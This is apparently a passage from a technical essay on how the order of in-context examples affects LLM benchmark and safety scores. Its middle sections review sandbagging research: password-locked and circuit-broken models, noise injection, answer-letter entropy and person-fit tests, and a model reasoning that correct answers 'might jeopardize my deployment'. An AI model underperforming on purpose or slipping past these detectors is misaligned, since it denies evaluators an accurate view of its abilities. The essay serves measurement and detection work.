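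A search over 16 orders with 250 development questions takes 4,000 runs of the model, eight times as many as a 500-question test. The full search by Li and colleagues takes 128,000. Before running either, an evaluator can try five or ten orders and measure the standard deviation of their scores. If it is half a point, the best of 128 orders should beat the average by no more than about 1.3 points, and some of that lead will be luck. If it is five points, or if the score collapses under one order, a search is clearly worthwhile.

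Trying several orders makes most sense when the evaluator can't train the model, the task has a short list of possible answers, and the score is close to a threshold that matters. Evaluators should usually choose good examples before they work on the order. *Order Matters* found that the choice of examples affects maths scores more than their order does, and in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), shuffling eight well-chosen image examples made almost no difference to the results.

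The order of examples can't explain a low score on an evaluation whose prompt has only one example, or none, as when the model gets only instructions and tools. The MMLU test by Greenblatt and colleagues used a one-shot prompt, so it had no order to search. Developers can also train a model on demonstrations instead of putting them in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3's weapons-related and hacking abilities, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. I don't know how many current frontier evaluations still use several examples in the prompt.

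## Sandbagging detection: telling hidden ability from an unlucky order

A model may score low on a test of a dangerous capability because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was poor, or because it is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). An unlucky order of examples is one kind of poor prompt. Before suspecting sandbagging, an evaluator needs to know how much the order alone could lower the score.

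### The noise floor

Suppose a model averages 70% over all orders of its examples, with a standard deviation of two points, which is close to the average standard deviation that Li and colleagues measured. An order that scores 67% is 1.5 standard deviations low. If scores follow a bell curve, about one order in 15 scores that low or lower, so a three-point shortfall is unremarkable. A score of 54% is eight standard deviations low, so order is no longer a believable explanation.

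The expected score is often a single measurement too, such as the score of an earlier version of the model under one order. Both scores then vary with the order, and the new one will be three or more points below the expected one about one time in seven even if the model's ability hasn't changed.

The two-point average can mislead, because the spread differs so much between models and tests. This table uses standard deviations from earlier sections and shows how often a random order would fall at least 3 or 16 points below the mean, again assuming a bell curve:

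| Model and test | Standard deviation | 3 points low | 16 points low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average over datasets | 1.2 | 0.6% | practically never |
| Average over models and datasets | 2.0 | 7% | practically never |
| Gemma-3 27B, MMLU | 5.3 | 29% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, DBPedia | 8.8 | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13 | 41% | 11% |

The last row comes from Verma's five orders, one of which scored 19 points below their mean. An evaluator can therefore rule out order as the cause of a 16-point shortfall only after measuring the spread across orders for that model on that test. Running several orders also lowers the floor, because an average over orders varies less than a single score (the next section gives the formulas).

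A shortfall well above the floor rules out order as the cause, but not other faults in the setup. In two of the papers on order search, for example, the GSM8K scores of two versions of Qwen2.5 7B differed by 16 points, probably because of the prompts or the scoring. An evaluator who expected the higher score and got the lower one might have wrongly suspected sandbagging.

### Why a rise does not prove intent

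If a new order raises a low score, the first order understated the model's ability, but the rise doesn't show whether the model was hiding that ability or the first order was unlucky. Llama 3 8B went from 33% to 64% on DBPedia when Li and colleagues searched for a good order, though nobody had told or trained it to underperform. A smaller rise may be due to chance alone.

Evaluators have misjudged models even with stronger methods than reordering examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected one of the sandbagging models of underperforming on a set of hacking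 challenges after a new prompt raised its score by eight points, but they also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models.

One of those honest models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, but it still scored like a small model, so the auditors wrongly concluded that it was hiding ability. On a noughts-and-crosses task, the small model they used as a trusted reference scored 97%, higher than some much larger models, which made the larger models look suspicious too. How much a low score reveals depends on how well founded the expected score is.

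In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on the relevant task for one of them. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, and the auditors got only two of five classifications right. The paper therefore recommends this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and treats detection as a separate and harder problem.

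Proof that a model had a hidden ability would not show who hid it or whether they meant to. The same paper points out that a developer could hide an ability by accident, for instance through training that was meant to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressed it. A developer could also hide an ability deliberately, without the model having any aim of its own.

### Why stability does not prove honesty

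A model that scores 30% under every order may be unable to do better, or it may have an ability that none of those orders brings out. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built models of the second kind, called password-locked models, by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Without the password, there is no particular reason to expect that reordering a few examples will stop the imitation.

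If a model's scores stay low whatever the order of the examples, the order isn't what is holding it back. The model could still either lack the ability or be hiding it.

### Correct examples and underperforming models

A more direct test is to show an underperforming model some correctly answered examples and see if it follows them. Greenblatt and colleagues anticipated this test when they password-locked a model on MMLU. Their prompt contained one correctly answered example, and they trained the model to answer badly despite it unless the password was present.

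In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave five correct examples to four models that had instructions and an incentive to answer wrongly. The table shows percent accuracy without and with the examples. The last column gives MMLU accuracy after light fine-tuning on four correct examples, with the instruction to underperform still in place. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons and cybercrime, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions.

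| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC-Challenge | MMLU, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25 → 73.00 | 30.25 → 63.83 | 17.75 → 87.08 | 57.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.25 → 51.33 | 48.75 → 48.33 | 47.50 → 61.08 | 60.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.50 → 20.00 | 14.50 → 22.42 | 6.50 → 12.58 | 74.45 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.25 → 15.58 | 24.75 → 19.92 | 16.50 → 6.42 | 64.85 |

On MMLU, the examples raised Qwen3-32B's score by 45.75 points, GPT-OSS-20B's by 4.08 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 3.50, but lowered Mistral-24B's by 8.67. The Llama result is the most worrying for an evaluator because a lucky order could produce a 3.5-point rise, yet fine-tuning showed that the model could score at least 54 points more. A small gain from examples is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden ability.

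The large gain for Qwen3-32B also does not identify sandbagging by itself. In Cobbina and Zhou's experiments, putting five examples before the question roughly doubled the average MMLU accuracy of ordinary models. Some of those models probably needed the examples to learn how to format an answer. To interpret a 46-point rise, an evaluator would have to know how much the same examples help the same model when it is not sandbagging.

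The very low scores are more informative. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, and on 400 questions it would almost never score as low as the 6.5% that Llama-3.3-70B got on ARC-Challenge. If a model gives valid answers and is wrong that consistently, it must have some information about the right ones. Mistral-24B dropped to 6.42% after reading five correct examples. Perhaps the examples clarified both the task and the instruction to get it wrong.

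In these experiments the instruction conflicts with the examples, so the results partly measure which of the two a model gives more weight. That could well depend on the order of the examples or on how far the instruction is from the question. Niyigaba and colleagues don't report how the scores changed with order. Their five-shot figures are consistent with averages over three runs of 400 questions, and the runs may have used different examples, but we can't tell from a single average how much order affected the scores.

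They also tested models with the suppression trained into the weights, following the designs in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues. Two versions of Mistral were password-locked. Two more had further training, called circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is absent.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
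| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples | 57.84 | 51.35 | 26.76 | 28.11 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.03 | 50.27 | 60.81 | 25.41 |
| Light fine-tuning | 39.24 | 21.46 | 55.19 | 33.95 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.62 | 15.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Five examples did better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models, which is surprising given how well fine-tuning worked for Greenblatt and colleagues. The locks may have been weak against prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that their own locked models were a poor test of elicitation by prompting, because they had made no special effort to make the locks resist it. They also found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Suppression that developed during ordinary training might therefore be harder to remove than these results suggest.

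The circuit-broken base model scored 27% with five examples and 61% when the evaluators started its answer with a short phrase committing it to answer correctly. An evaluator who had tried only examples, in any number of orders, would have missed more than half of the 61% that a different prompt elicited.

### Adding noise to the weights

Reordering the examples is a weak test for sandbagging partly because it can raise an honest model's score as easily as lower it, whereas adding random noise to the weights should almost always lower it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this difference to detect sandbagging in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise might disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it destroys the underlying ability, so a sandbagging model's score could rise before it falls.

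The method adds random numbers from a bell curve to the weights, at 100 noise levels up to a standard deviation of 0.01, and repeats this with five random seeds. If $b$ is the model's accuracy without noise and $m$ the best accuracy of any noisy copy, the improvement ratio is

$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}.$$

A model that goes from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 with honest prompts and from 1.18 to 10.29 with prompts to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.12 and 5.00. A simple classifier trained on the ratios was 96% accurate on models outside its training data.

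The separation is narrower than the largest ratios suggest. The highest honest ratio, 1.14, and the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.18, both come from Llama 3 8B, but on different tests. Picking the best of about 500 noisy copies also favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of many orders does. The honest scores partly control for this, but they came from the same models answering normally, so they started higher and had less room to rise. A model that really couldn't score above 20% would have been a stricter and more useful control.

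One experiment came closer to sandbagging without instructions. The prompt asked Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems, but a developer's note in its files said the company would not deploy it if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two noisy copies got all 30. In the control, where the note warned against doing badly, the improvement ratio was only 1.075, equivalent to a rise from 93% to 100%.

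The evidence of intent in this case came from the model's written reasoning, not from the rise. In one wrong answer, it wrote that "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment", and Tice and colleagues found similar reasons across all five seeds. The two copies that got everything right didn't mention the note's incentives. Written reasons like these are more direct evidence than any pattern of scores, with or without noise, but an evaluator can use them only if the model writes them down.

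Noise also worked less well for Niyigaba and colleagues. On MMLU, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 56% and of Llama-3.3-70B from 17% to 41%, but the Llama result had a standard deviation of 19 points over five trials. It made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and on the locked models it was the worst method in the table above. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned the noise on separate questions instead of taking the best result on the test, which reduces the role of luck and may explain part of the gap between the two papers.

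### Answers that pile up on a few letters

An evaluator who can't change the weights can still look at which answers a model gives. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) uses an idea from clinical tests for faked memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, so a score clearly below chance suggests they know the right answers and are avoiding them.

In the study, three small models were told to underperform on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The prompts contained no examples, so example order couldn't have affected the results. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance rate of 10%. Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4% when told to pick the least likely option. The general wording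 of the instruction to underperform may be why it didn't produce the below-chance scores that Niyigaba and colleagues got from larger models by explicitly pushing them towards wrong answers.

Llama-3-8B did something else. It gave the letters E and F for 58% of the questions, whatever the right answer was. Response-position entropy measures this kind of concentration. If $p_v$ is the share of answers that go to letter $v$, then

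$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 10}\sum_{v=\mathrm{A}}^{\mathrm{J}}p_v\ln p_v,$$

which is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 with an honest prompt to 0.793 with the instruction to underperform.

The options were always in the same order, so the wrong answers at E and F might just have been unusually tempting. In a second study, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, moved every option along by a random number of places and compared the answers before and after. These were the results with the options in their original order:

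| Model | Entropy, honest | Entropy, told to underperform | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, told to underperform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.681 | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.969 | 0.974 | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 | 0.983 | 43.0% | 40.5% |

Qwen and Phi didn't comply. Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.3 points and Phi's by 2.5, and their answers stayed spread over the letters. Llama's accuracy fell by 16.3 points, and about half of its answers were now E. Moving the options barely changed E's share, which went from 51.2% to 49.9%.

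Cacioli's preregistered test gave an ambiguous result. It required Llama to keep the same letter on more than 50% of questions after the answer options moved, and Llama did so on 37.3%. On 19.7% it changed letters to keep the same answer text, and on the remaining 43.0% it did neither.

Cacioli puts more weight on the stable overall distribution and calls the preference for E, F and G largely independent of content. The item-level figures support a weaker version of that claim. If the model had ignored the question and drawn a letter at random from these distributions each time, it would have repeated its letter on about 31% of questions, not far below the observed 37.3%. But it would have chosen the same answer text again only about 8% of the time, compared with the observed 19.7%.

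Accuracy by letter also shows that some of the model's knowledge was still affecting its answers, along with a strong preference for certain letters. After the move, the model chose E on half of all questions, but on 72.1% of those where E was correct. It chose G on 12.8% of all questions, but on 34.0% of those where G was correct.

The entropy also depends on details of the setup. Both studies used the same model and the same 2,000 questions, with no randomness in the decoding, but the entropy under the instruction to underperform was 0.793 in the first and 0.681 in the second. Presumably the prompts differed.

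Low entropy is a warning sign that is easy to check using only the model's answers. Cacioli acknowledges that its false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters especially for prompts with examples. The examples can make an honest model favour certain letters, as they seem to have done with the small Qwen3-1.7B, and that lowers its entropy. An evaluator would need to compare the entropy with that of an honest run using the same examples in the same order.

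### Response patterns that do not fit

Item response theory, which test designers use for school and psychological exams, looks at which questions a model gets right as well as how many. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A model with ability $\theta$ gets the question right with probability

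$$P_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

A model with $\theta=1$ should answer an easy question ($a=1.5$, $b=-1$) correctly 95% of the time and a hard one ($a=1.5$, $b=2$) 18% of the time. The probability of getting only the easy one right is 0.78, compared with 0.009 for getting only the hard one right, though the total score is the same. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to a whole test. It takes the log-probability of the model's pattern of answers, subtracts the value expected at the model's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the pattern is unusual for that ability.

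Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to safety tests, using the answers of up to 192 models to estimate each question's difficulty. To imitate sandbagging, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The test was HarmBench, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. A refusal counted as the right answer, so the models were appearing safer than they normally are rather than hiding an ability.

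They set the threshold so that the statistic would flag 10% of ordinary models by mistake. These are the shares of sandbagging runs that it caught, along with the results of adding a second test, which compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate:

| Where the model was over-cautious | Person-fit alone | With the second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In its weakest category of harm | 90% | 94–97% |
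| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% | 94–97% |
| On every question | 35% | 94–97% |

Person-fit works best on selective changes because these make some answers inconsistent with the rest. A model that is more cautious everywhere looks like a model with a higher score, so the change can only be detected by comparison with the earlier estimate. The paper's 10% false-alarm rate is for person-fit alone, and flagging a model when either test is positive will usually produce more false alarms.

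Even a 10% false-positive rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 are sandbagging selectively and the statistic catches 90% of them. It will flag those 45 and 95 of the 950 honest models, so about two-thirds of the flagged models will be honest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the flagged models as ones an auditor would re-examine, which seems the right use for such a test.

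Demonstration order could add to the false alarms. An order that flips only borderline answers shouldn't look odd, because the statistic already allows for mixed results on those questions. But an order that biases a model toward one label will make it miss easy questions with the other label and get some hard ones right by luck. That pattern could resemble selective sandbagging. The study varied the instructions in the system prompt, not the order of any examples, so how often this would happen is unknown.

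### The missing experiment

The studies of order tested models that had no reason to underperform, and the sandbagging results above don't isolate the effect of order. To connect the two lines of research, researchers would have to test an honest and a suppressed version of the same model with the same set of example orders.

A password-locked model suits this well, since adding the password gives an honest version with identical weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* comes with public copies of its models, so nobody would need to train new ones. The design could be as follows:

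1. Choose eight correctly answered examples and put them in 30 random orders.
2. Run the locked model on the same 500 questions under each order, once with the password and once without.
3. Do the same with an honest weaker model that scores about as low as the locked one does without its password.
4. Record every answer, so that changed answers, letter entropy and person-fit are available as well as accuracy.
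5. Repeat with other sets of examples, and with no examples at all.

One set of examples would take 45,000 model runs, about a third as many as in the full order search by Li and colleagues. The weaker model serves as a comparison because low scores can reduce the spread by themselves, and a small spread could otherwise be mistaken for a sign of suppression.

The main quantity of interest is the gap between the honest and the suppressed version under each order $j$,

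$$g_j=a_j^{\text{honest}}-a_j^{\text{suppressed}},$$

where $a_j$ is accuracy. If the gap is nearly the same for every order, then order only adds noise, and an evaluator who averages over orders has dealt with it. If the gap shrinks a lot under some orders, and does so again on new questions, then searching over orders could help to bring out a suppressed ability.

The spread across orders might also help detect sandbagging. If the suppressed version varied with order much more than both the honest version and the weaker model, an unusually large spread would be a reason to look closer. But a model that has learned to disregard correct examples might instead vary less than an honest one. Thirty orders would be enough to see a substantial difference, because chance alone would rarely make two measured standard deviations differ by a factor of more than about 1.45. With five orders, that factor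 would be 3.1.

A password lock is an artificial kind of suppression, so the result might not carry over to a model that underperforms because of something it has read or inferred. The Mistral Large setup offers a second case, in which the weights stay the same and only the developer's note changes, warning against either doing well or doing badly. Researchers could add examples to both versions and shuffle them in the same way.

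## Safety evaluations that can be reproduced

Example order can change how often a model refuses harmful requests as well as how many questions it gets right. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, measured the effect on refusals in four open models, using harmful requests placed after a conversation of 64 exchanges. They arranged the same mix of exchanges in five orders.

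| Model | Compliance with no earlier exchanges | Gap between highest and lowest order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | about 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | about 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 1 to 2 points |

Chance can't explain the three large gaps. Each compliance rate comes from 1,404 harmful requests, run with two different samples of exchanges, so its sampling error is at most about 1.3 points. The orders are task-preserving, because the model should refuse the request in every one. Reordering alone changed Gemma's compliance rate by more than the 23.5 points that separate the most and least compliant of the four models when there are no earlier exchanges.

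The 35 points don't show what random shuffling would do, because only one of the five orders was random. The other four followed fixed patterns, and a shuffle would produce each of them less than once in a quintillion tries. An evaluator who only shuffled would therefore miss the extremes, which Dai and Patel attribute to recency bias. The worst order is also hard to predict. With a second mix of exchanges, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests under one order and 22 to 32% under the others. With a third mix, a different order gave the highest rate.

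### Where the error in a score comes from

To say how far a score might be off, an evaluator has to separate the effect of order from other sources of variation. Let $y_{ijr}$ be the result on question $i$ under order $j$ in run $r$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$y_{ijr}=\mu+a_i+o_j+c_{ij}+e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all questions and orders, $a_i$ is how easy the question is, and $o_j$ is the lasting effect of the order, which raises or lowers the whole score. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that question in that order, and $e_{ijr}$ is the chance variation between runs of the same prompt. If the model answers $N$ questions under each of $K$ orders, with $R$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

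$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{NK}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NKR}.$$

More questions reduce every term except the second, which only more orders can reduce.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, derives a longer version of this formula that also covers judge models and temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. His version replaces the term for order with one for prompt variants. He requires all the variants to measure the same thing, and random orders that preserve the task clearly do.

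Suppose a model averages 70% over all orders, and the lasting effect of order has a standard deviation of two percentage points. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which covers the other three terms together. With 10,000 questions, these contribute a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/10{,}000}$, or 0.46 points. If every question uses the same order, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.46^2+2^2}\approx 2.05\text{ points}.$$

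Averaging over ten orders reduces it to

$$\sqrt{0.46^2+2^2/10}\approx 0.78\text{ points}.$$

The evaluator can get this by using each order for a different tenth of the questions, without running every question ten times. All the designs in a row of the table below therefore take the same number of model runs. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Questions | One order | Ten orders | A new order for each question |
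| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With one order, going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 reduces the standard error by 0.04 points. Adding those questions also makes the usual error bars more misleading. An evaluator who ignores order would calculate a standard error of 0.46 points for 10,000 questions and report a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9. That interval would contain the model's average over orders only 34% of the time. The corresponding figures are 84% for 500 questions and 11% for 100,000. Messing found the same kind of decline in simulations that left out the variance from prompts and judges. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

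Accounting for example order can change a safety decision. Suppose a developer applies stricter protections once the upper limit of a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge reaches 72%. A model that scores 70%, with an upper limit of 70.9%, would not trigger them. If the evaluator includes the variation from example order, the upper limit rises to 74.0% and the stricter protections apply.

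### Lasting effects and flipped answers

The two points in this example are a lasting effect, which would remain however many questions the test had. A measured spread of two points, such as the average that Li and colleagues found on 500 questions, is usually a mixture of lasting effects and individual answers flipping between right and wrong. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across orders on $n$ questions, then

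$$s^2\approx\sigma_o^2+\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

An evaluator who has kept the individual answers can separate the two parts by comparing two random orders and finding the share of questions that the model gets right under only one of them. Half of that share estimates $\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2$. If the share is 20%, the estimate is 0.10, and on 500 questions flipping alone produces a spread of $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.41 points. If the measured spread is 2.0 points, the lasting effect accounts for $\sqrt{2.0^2-1.41^2}$, or about 1.41 points.

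On 10,000 questions, the flipping would shrink to 0.32 points and the lasting effect would still be 1.41. The standard error with one order would fall from 2.05 points to about 1.5, still three times what the usual formula gives. With only a few orders, this subtraction is imprecise and can give a negative variance, in which case the data don't show a lasting effect.

Flipping can account for a large share of the variance in single answers and still add little error to the score on a large test. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos or stray characters. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were right, though this share also includes chance variation because each prompt was run only once. In the example above, flipping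 makes up almost half of the variance (0.10 of 0.21) but contributes only 0.32 points to the error on a 10,000-question test.

Flipping still matters to anyone who relies on single answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both how much the average score changes across prompt templates and how much the result on a single question changes. The second measure can make a weak model look stable, because a question that the model always gets wrong adds no variance. The paper therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template. The same measure would work for orders, but the evaluator should report how many orders they tested, because more orders give the model more chances to get a question right by luck, so more questions qualify.

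### When two models share an order

Evaluators often give two models the same prompt and assume that its effects cancel in the comparison. For order, this depends on whether the same orders help both models. If the lasting effects have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the order contributes

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

to the standard error of the difference between the scores. With two points for each model, that is zero if the effects are perfectly correlated, 2.0 points if the correlation is 0.5, and 2.8 points if there is none. In the last case, sharing an order is no better than giving each model its own. Even a perfect correlation isn't enough if the effects differ in size. With two points for one model and half a point for the other, 1.5 points remain.

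The evidence suggests that order effects often don't cancel out when models are compared on the same orders. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, orders that worked well for one model did not carry over to others. Dai and Patel gave all four models the same five arrangements, yet the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS must have varied by about 33 points, because one model's results moved by 35 points and the other's by at most two.

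*Brittlebench* tested prompt changes other than reordering examples and found that some affected models much more unevenly than others. Typos and other word-level changes lowered all eight models' scores by roughly the same amount, between 6.5 and 9.4 points in the worst case, averaged over six benchmarks, so comparing models on the same misspelled questions would be reasonably fair. But padding the prompt with extra characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure needs some caution because a ranking of eight models changes whenever any two neighbours swap places, and two models with nearly equal scores can swap by chance.

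*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Mizrahi and colleagues found negatively correlated model rankings between at least one pair of paraphrased prompts in 15 of the 25 tasks they studied, meaning that models that did well with one wording tended to do badly with the other.

One shared order is fair if the question is which model does better with that exact prompt, for instance because a company will use it in a product. For a more general claim, the evaluator can run both models on several shared orders and look at the difference under each. Here is an invented case:

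| Order | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 69 | +3 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 | +1 |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| 4 | 73 | 69 | +4 |
| 5 | 69 | 70 | −1 |

Model A leads by one point on average. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which gives a standard error of 1.1, so the data don't show which model is better. An evaluator who had run only the fourth order would have reported a clear win for A. (This standard error applies to these particular questions. A claim about similar questions in general also needs the error from sampling questions.)

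### What evaluation software does by default

Evaluation software usually picks the examples with a random number generator that starts from a seed, a number that lets the same random choices be repeated. The widely used open-source package lm-evaluation-harness has a fixed default seed for choosing examples and saves the seed with the results, according to *Entry Points* in its documentation. The source code of Oumi, another evaluation tool, gives lm-evaluation-harness' default as 1234. *GSM8K* in Inspect Evals, a collection from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, uses ten randomly chosen examples and a seed of 42 by default. If the evaluator switches off shuffling, the test uses the first ten examples in the file.

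A fixed seed makes a result repeatable. But if two teams both keep the default seed and get the same score, their agreement doesn't show how the model would do under another order, because both used the same random draw. The seed matters less if the software draws again for every question, as in the last column of the table of standard errors.

Changing the seed usually changes both which examples appear and their order. Running five seeds is therefore a good way to estimate the combined error, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

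The harness can also repeat each request and calculate standard errors by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples from the existing results and measuring how much the score varies between them. Repeating a request reruns the same prompt, and bootstrapping over questions reuses existing results, so if the evaluator has run only one order of examples, neither method can detect how other orders would change the score.

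A seed and a number of examples may not be enough to rebuild the prompt either. The harness has two functions for running a test, and by default only one of them presents the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. AISBench, another benchmarking tool, can use no examples, a fixed set or a random set. Its documentation warns that a test with the "no examples" setting may still contain some, because whoever writes the test can put them directly into the template. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes more generally that evaluators implement benchmarks differently under the same name.

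Published error bars rarely account for the variance due to prompts. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated out this variance, though some, such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, did give confidence intervals for the sampling of questions.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have started to publish advice on running such tests, but the effect of example order gets little direct attention. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

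The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published the guidance in July. It asks evaluators to keep full logs that include the model's inputs, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings, such as inference settings, prompt templates and scoring. Logging the inputs would preserve the order of the in-context examples, because the order is part of the input. A prompt template alone may not fix the order if the software fills in the examples later.

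The guidance also recommends several trials per question and some measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error. The trials are meant to measure sampling variation, so an evaluator could follow this advice using a single example order, without measuring the effect of order.

For comparisons between models, the International Network says that scoring should always be the same for all models but prompting may differ. A prompt that works badly for a model is a poor test of what that model can do. An evaluator could therefore reasonably choose a separate example order for each model, provided that they try the same number of orders for each and take the final score from questions not used in the search, to avoid the bias from picking the best of many orders.

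For that purpose, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to tune the prompt and the rest for the final score. On a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from the questions alone would be around four points, twice the order effect in the worked example, so the evaluator might gain less from choosing a good order than from keeping more questions for the final test. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, however, and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

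This guidance does not cover refusal testing or tests of how a model is inclined to behave, so it would not cover the experiment by Dai and Patel, although its order effects are among the largest in recent models. European rules may apply more broadly. The network notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible.

Statistical advice is more precise about uncertainty, but it mostly covers uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Benchmark accuracy has narrower error bars because they don't have to account for which questions the benchmark happened to include. Choosing between the two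 doesn't change the uncertainty from example order, because a score from one order is an uncertain estimate of the average over orders in either case.

NIST also splits the variance in results into a part between questions and a part within them. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skills for teaching second languages, does something similar, following Miller's 2024 recommendations. It ran each of 1,000 tasks three times and found that 85 to 92% of the variance was between tasks, so a fourth run would have added little. But if every run used the same order, a lasting order effect would appear in neither part, because it would raise or lower all the results together.

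Biderman and colleagues come closest to asking for what is needed here. *GYROval* summarises their advice as reporting variation between questions, between runs, and between prompts or scoring methods. Example order belongs to the third kind. *GYROval* reports only the first and states that variation between prompts is outside its scope. That is a reasonable minimum, since readers at least learn what the error bars leave out.

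### What an evaluation report should state

A report on a test with examples in the prompt could cover order in a few lines. Here is how the result of the worked example might look, with invented details:

> The model answered 70.0% of 10,000 questions correctly. Every prompt contained the same eight examples in one of ten random orders, with 1,000 questions per order. The standard error, which includes variation between orders, is 0.8 points. Accuracy for each order ranged from 66.1% to 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Rerunning 500 prompts unchanged altered 3% of the answers.

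The reruns matter even when random sampling is turned off. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues, who set the temperature to zero and still found standard deviations of up to nine points between runs because of differences in computing infrastructure.

To let someone else repeat the test, the evaluator should also provide:

- the full prompts, which settle the choice of examples, their order and their format all at once
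- the seed and the version of the software and dataset, since the same seed can give different examples after an update
- how the orders were chosen, and on which questions, if the evaluator picked one for its score
- the individual answers under each order, so that others can separate flipping from lasting effects
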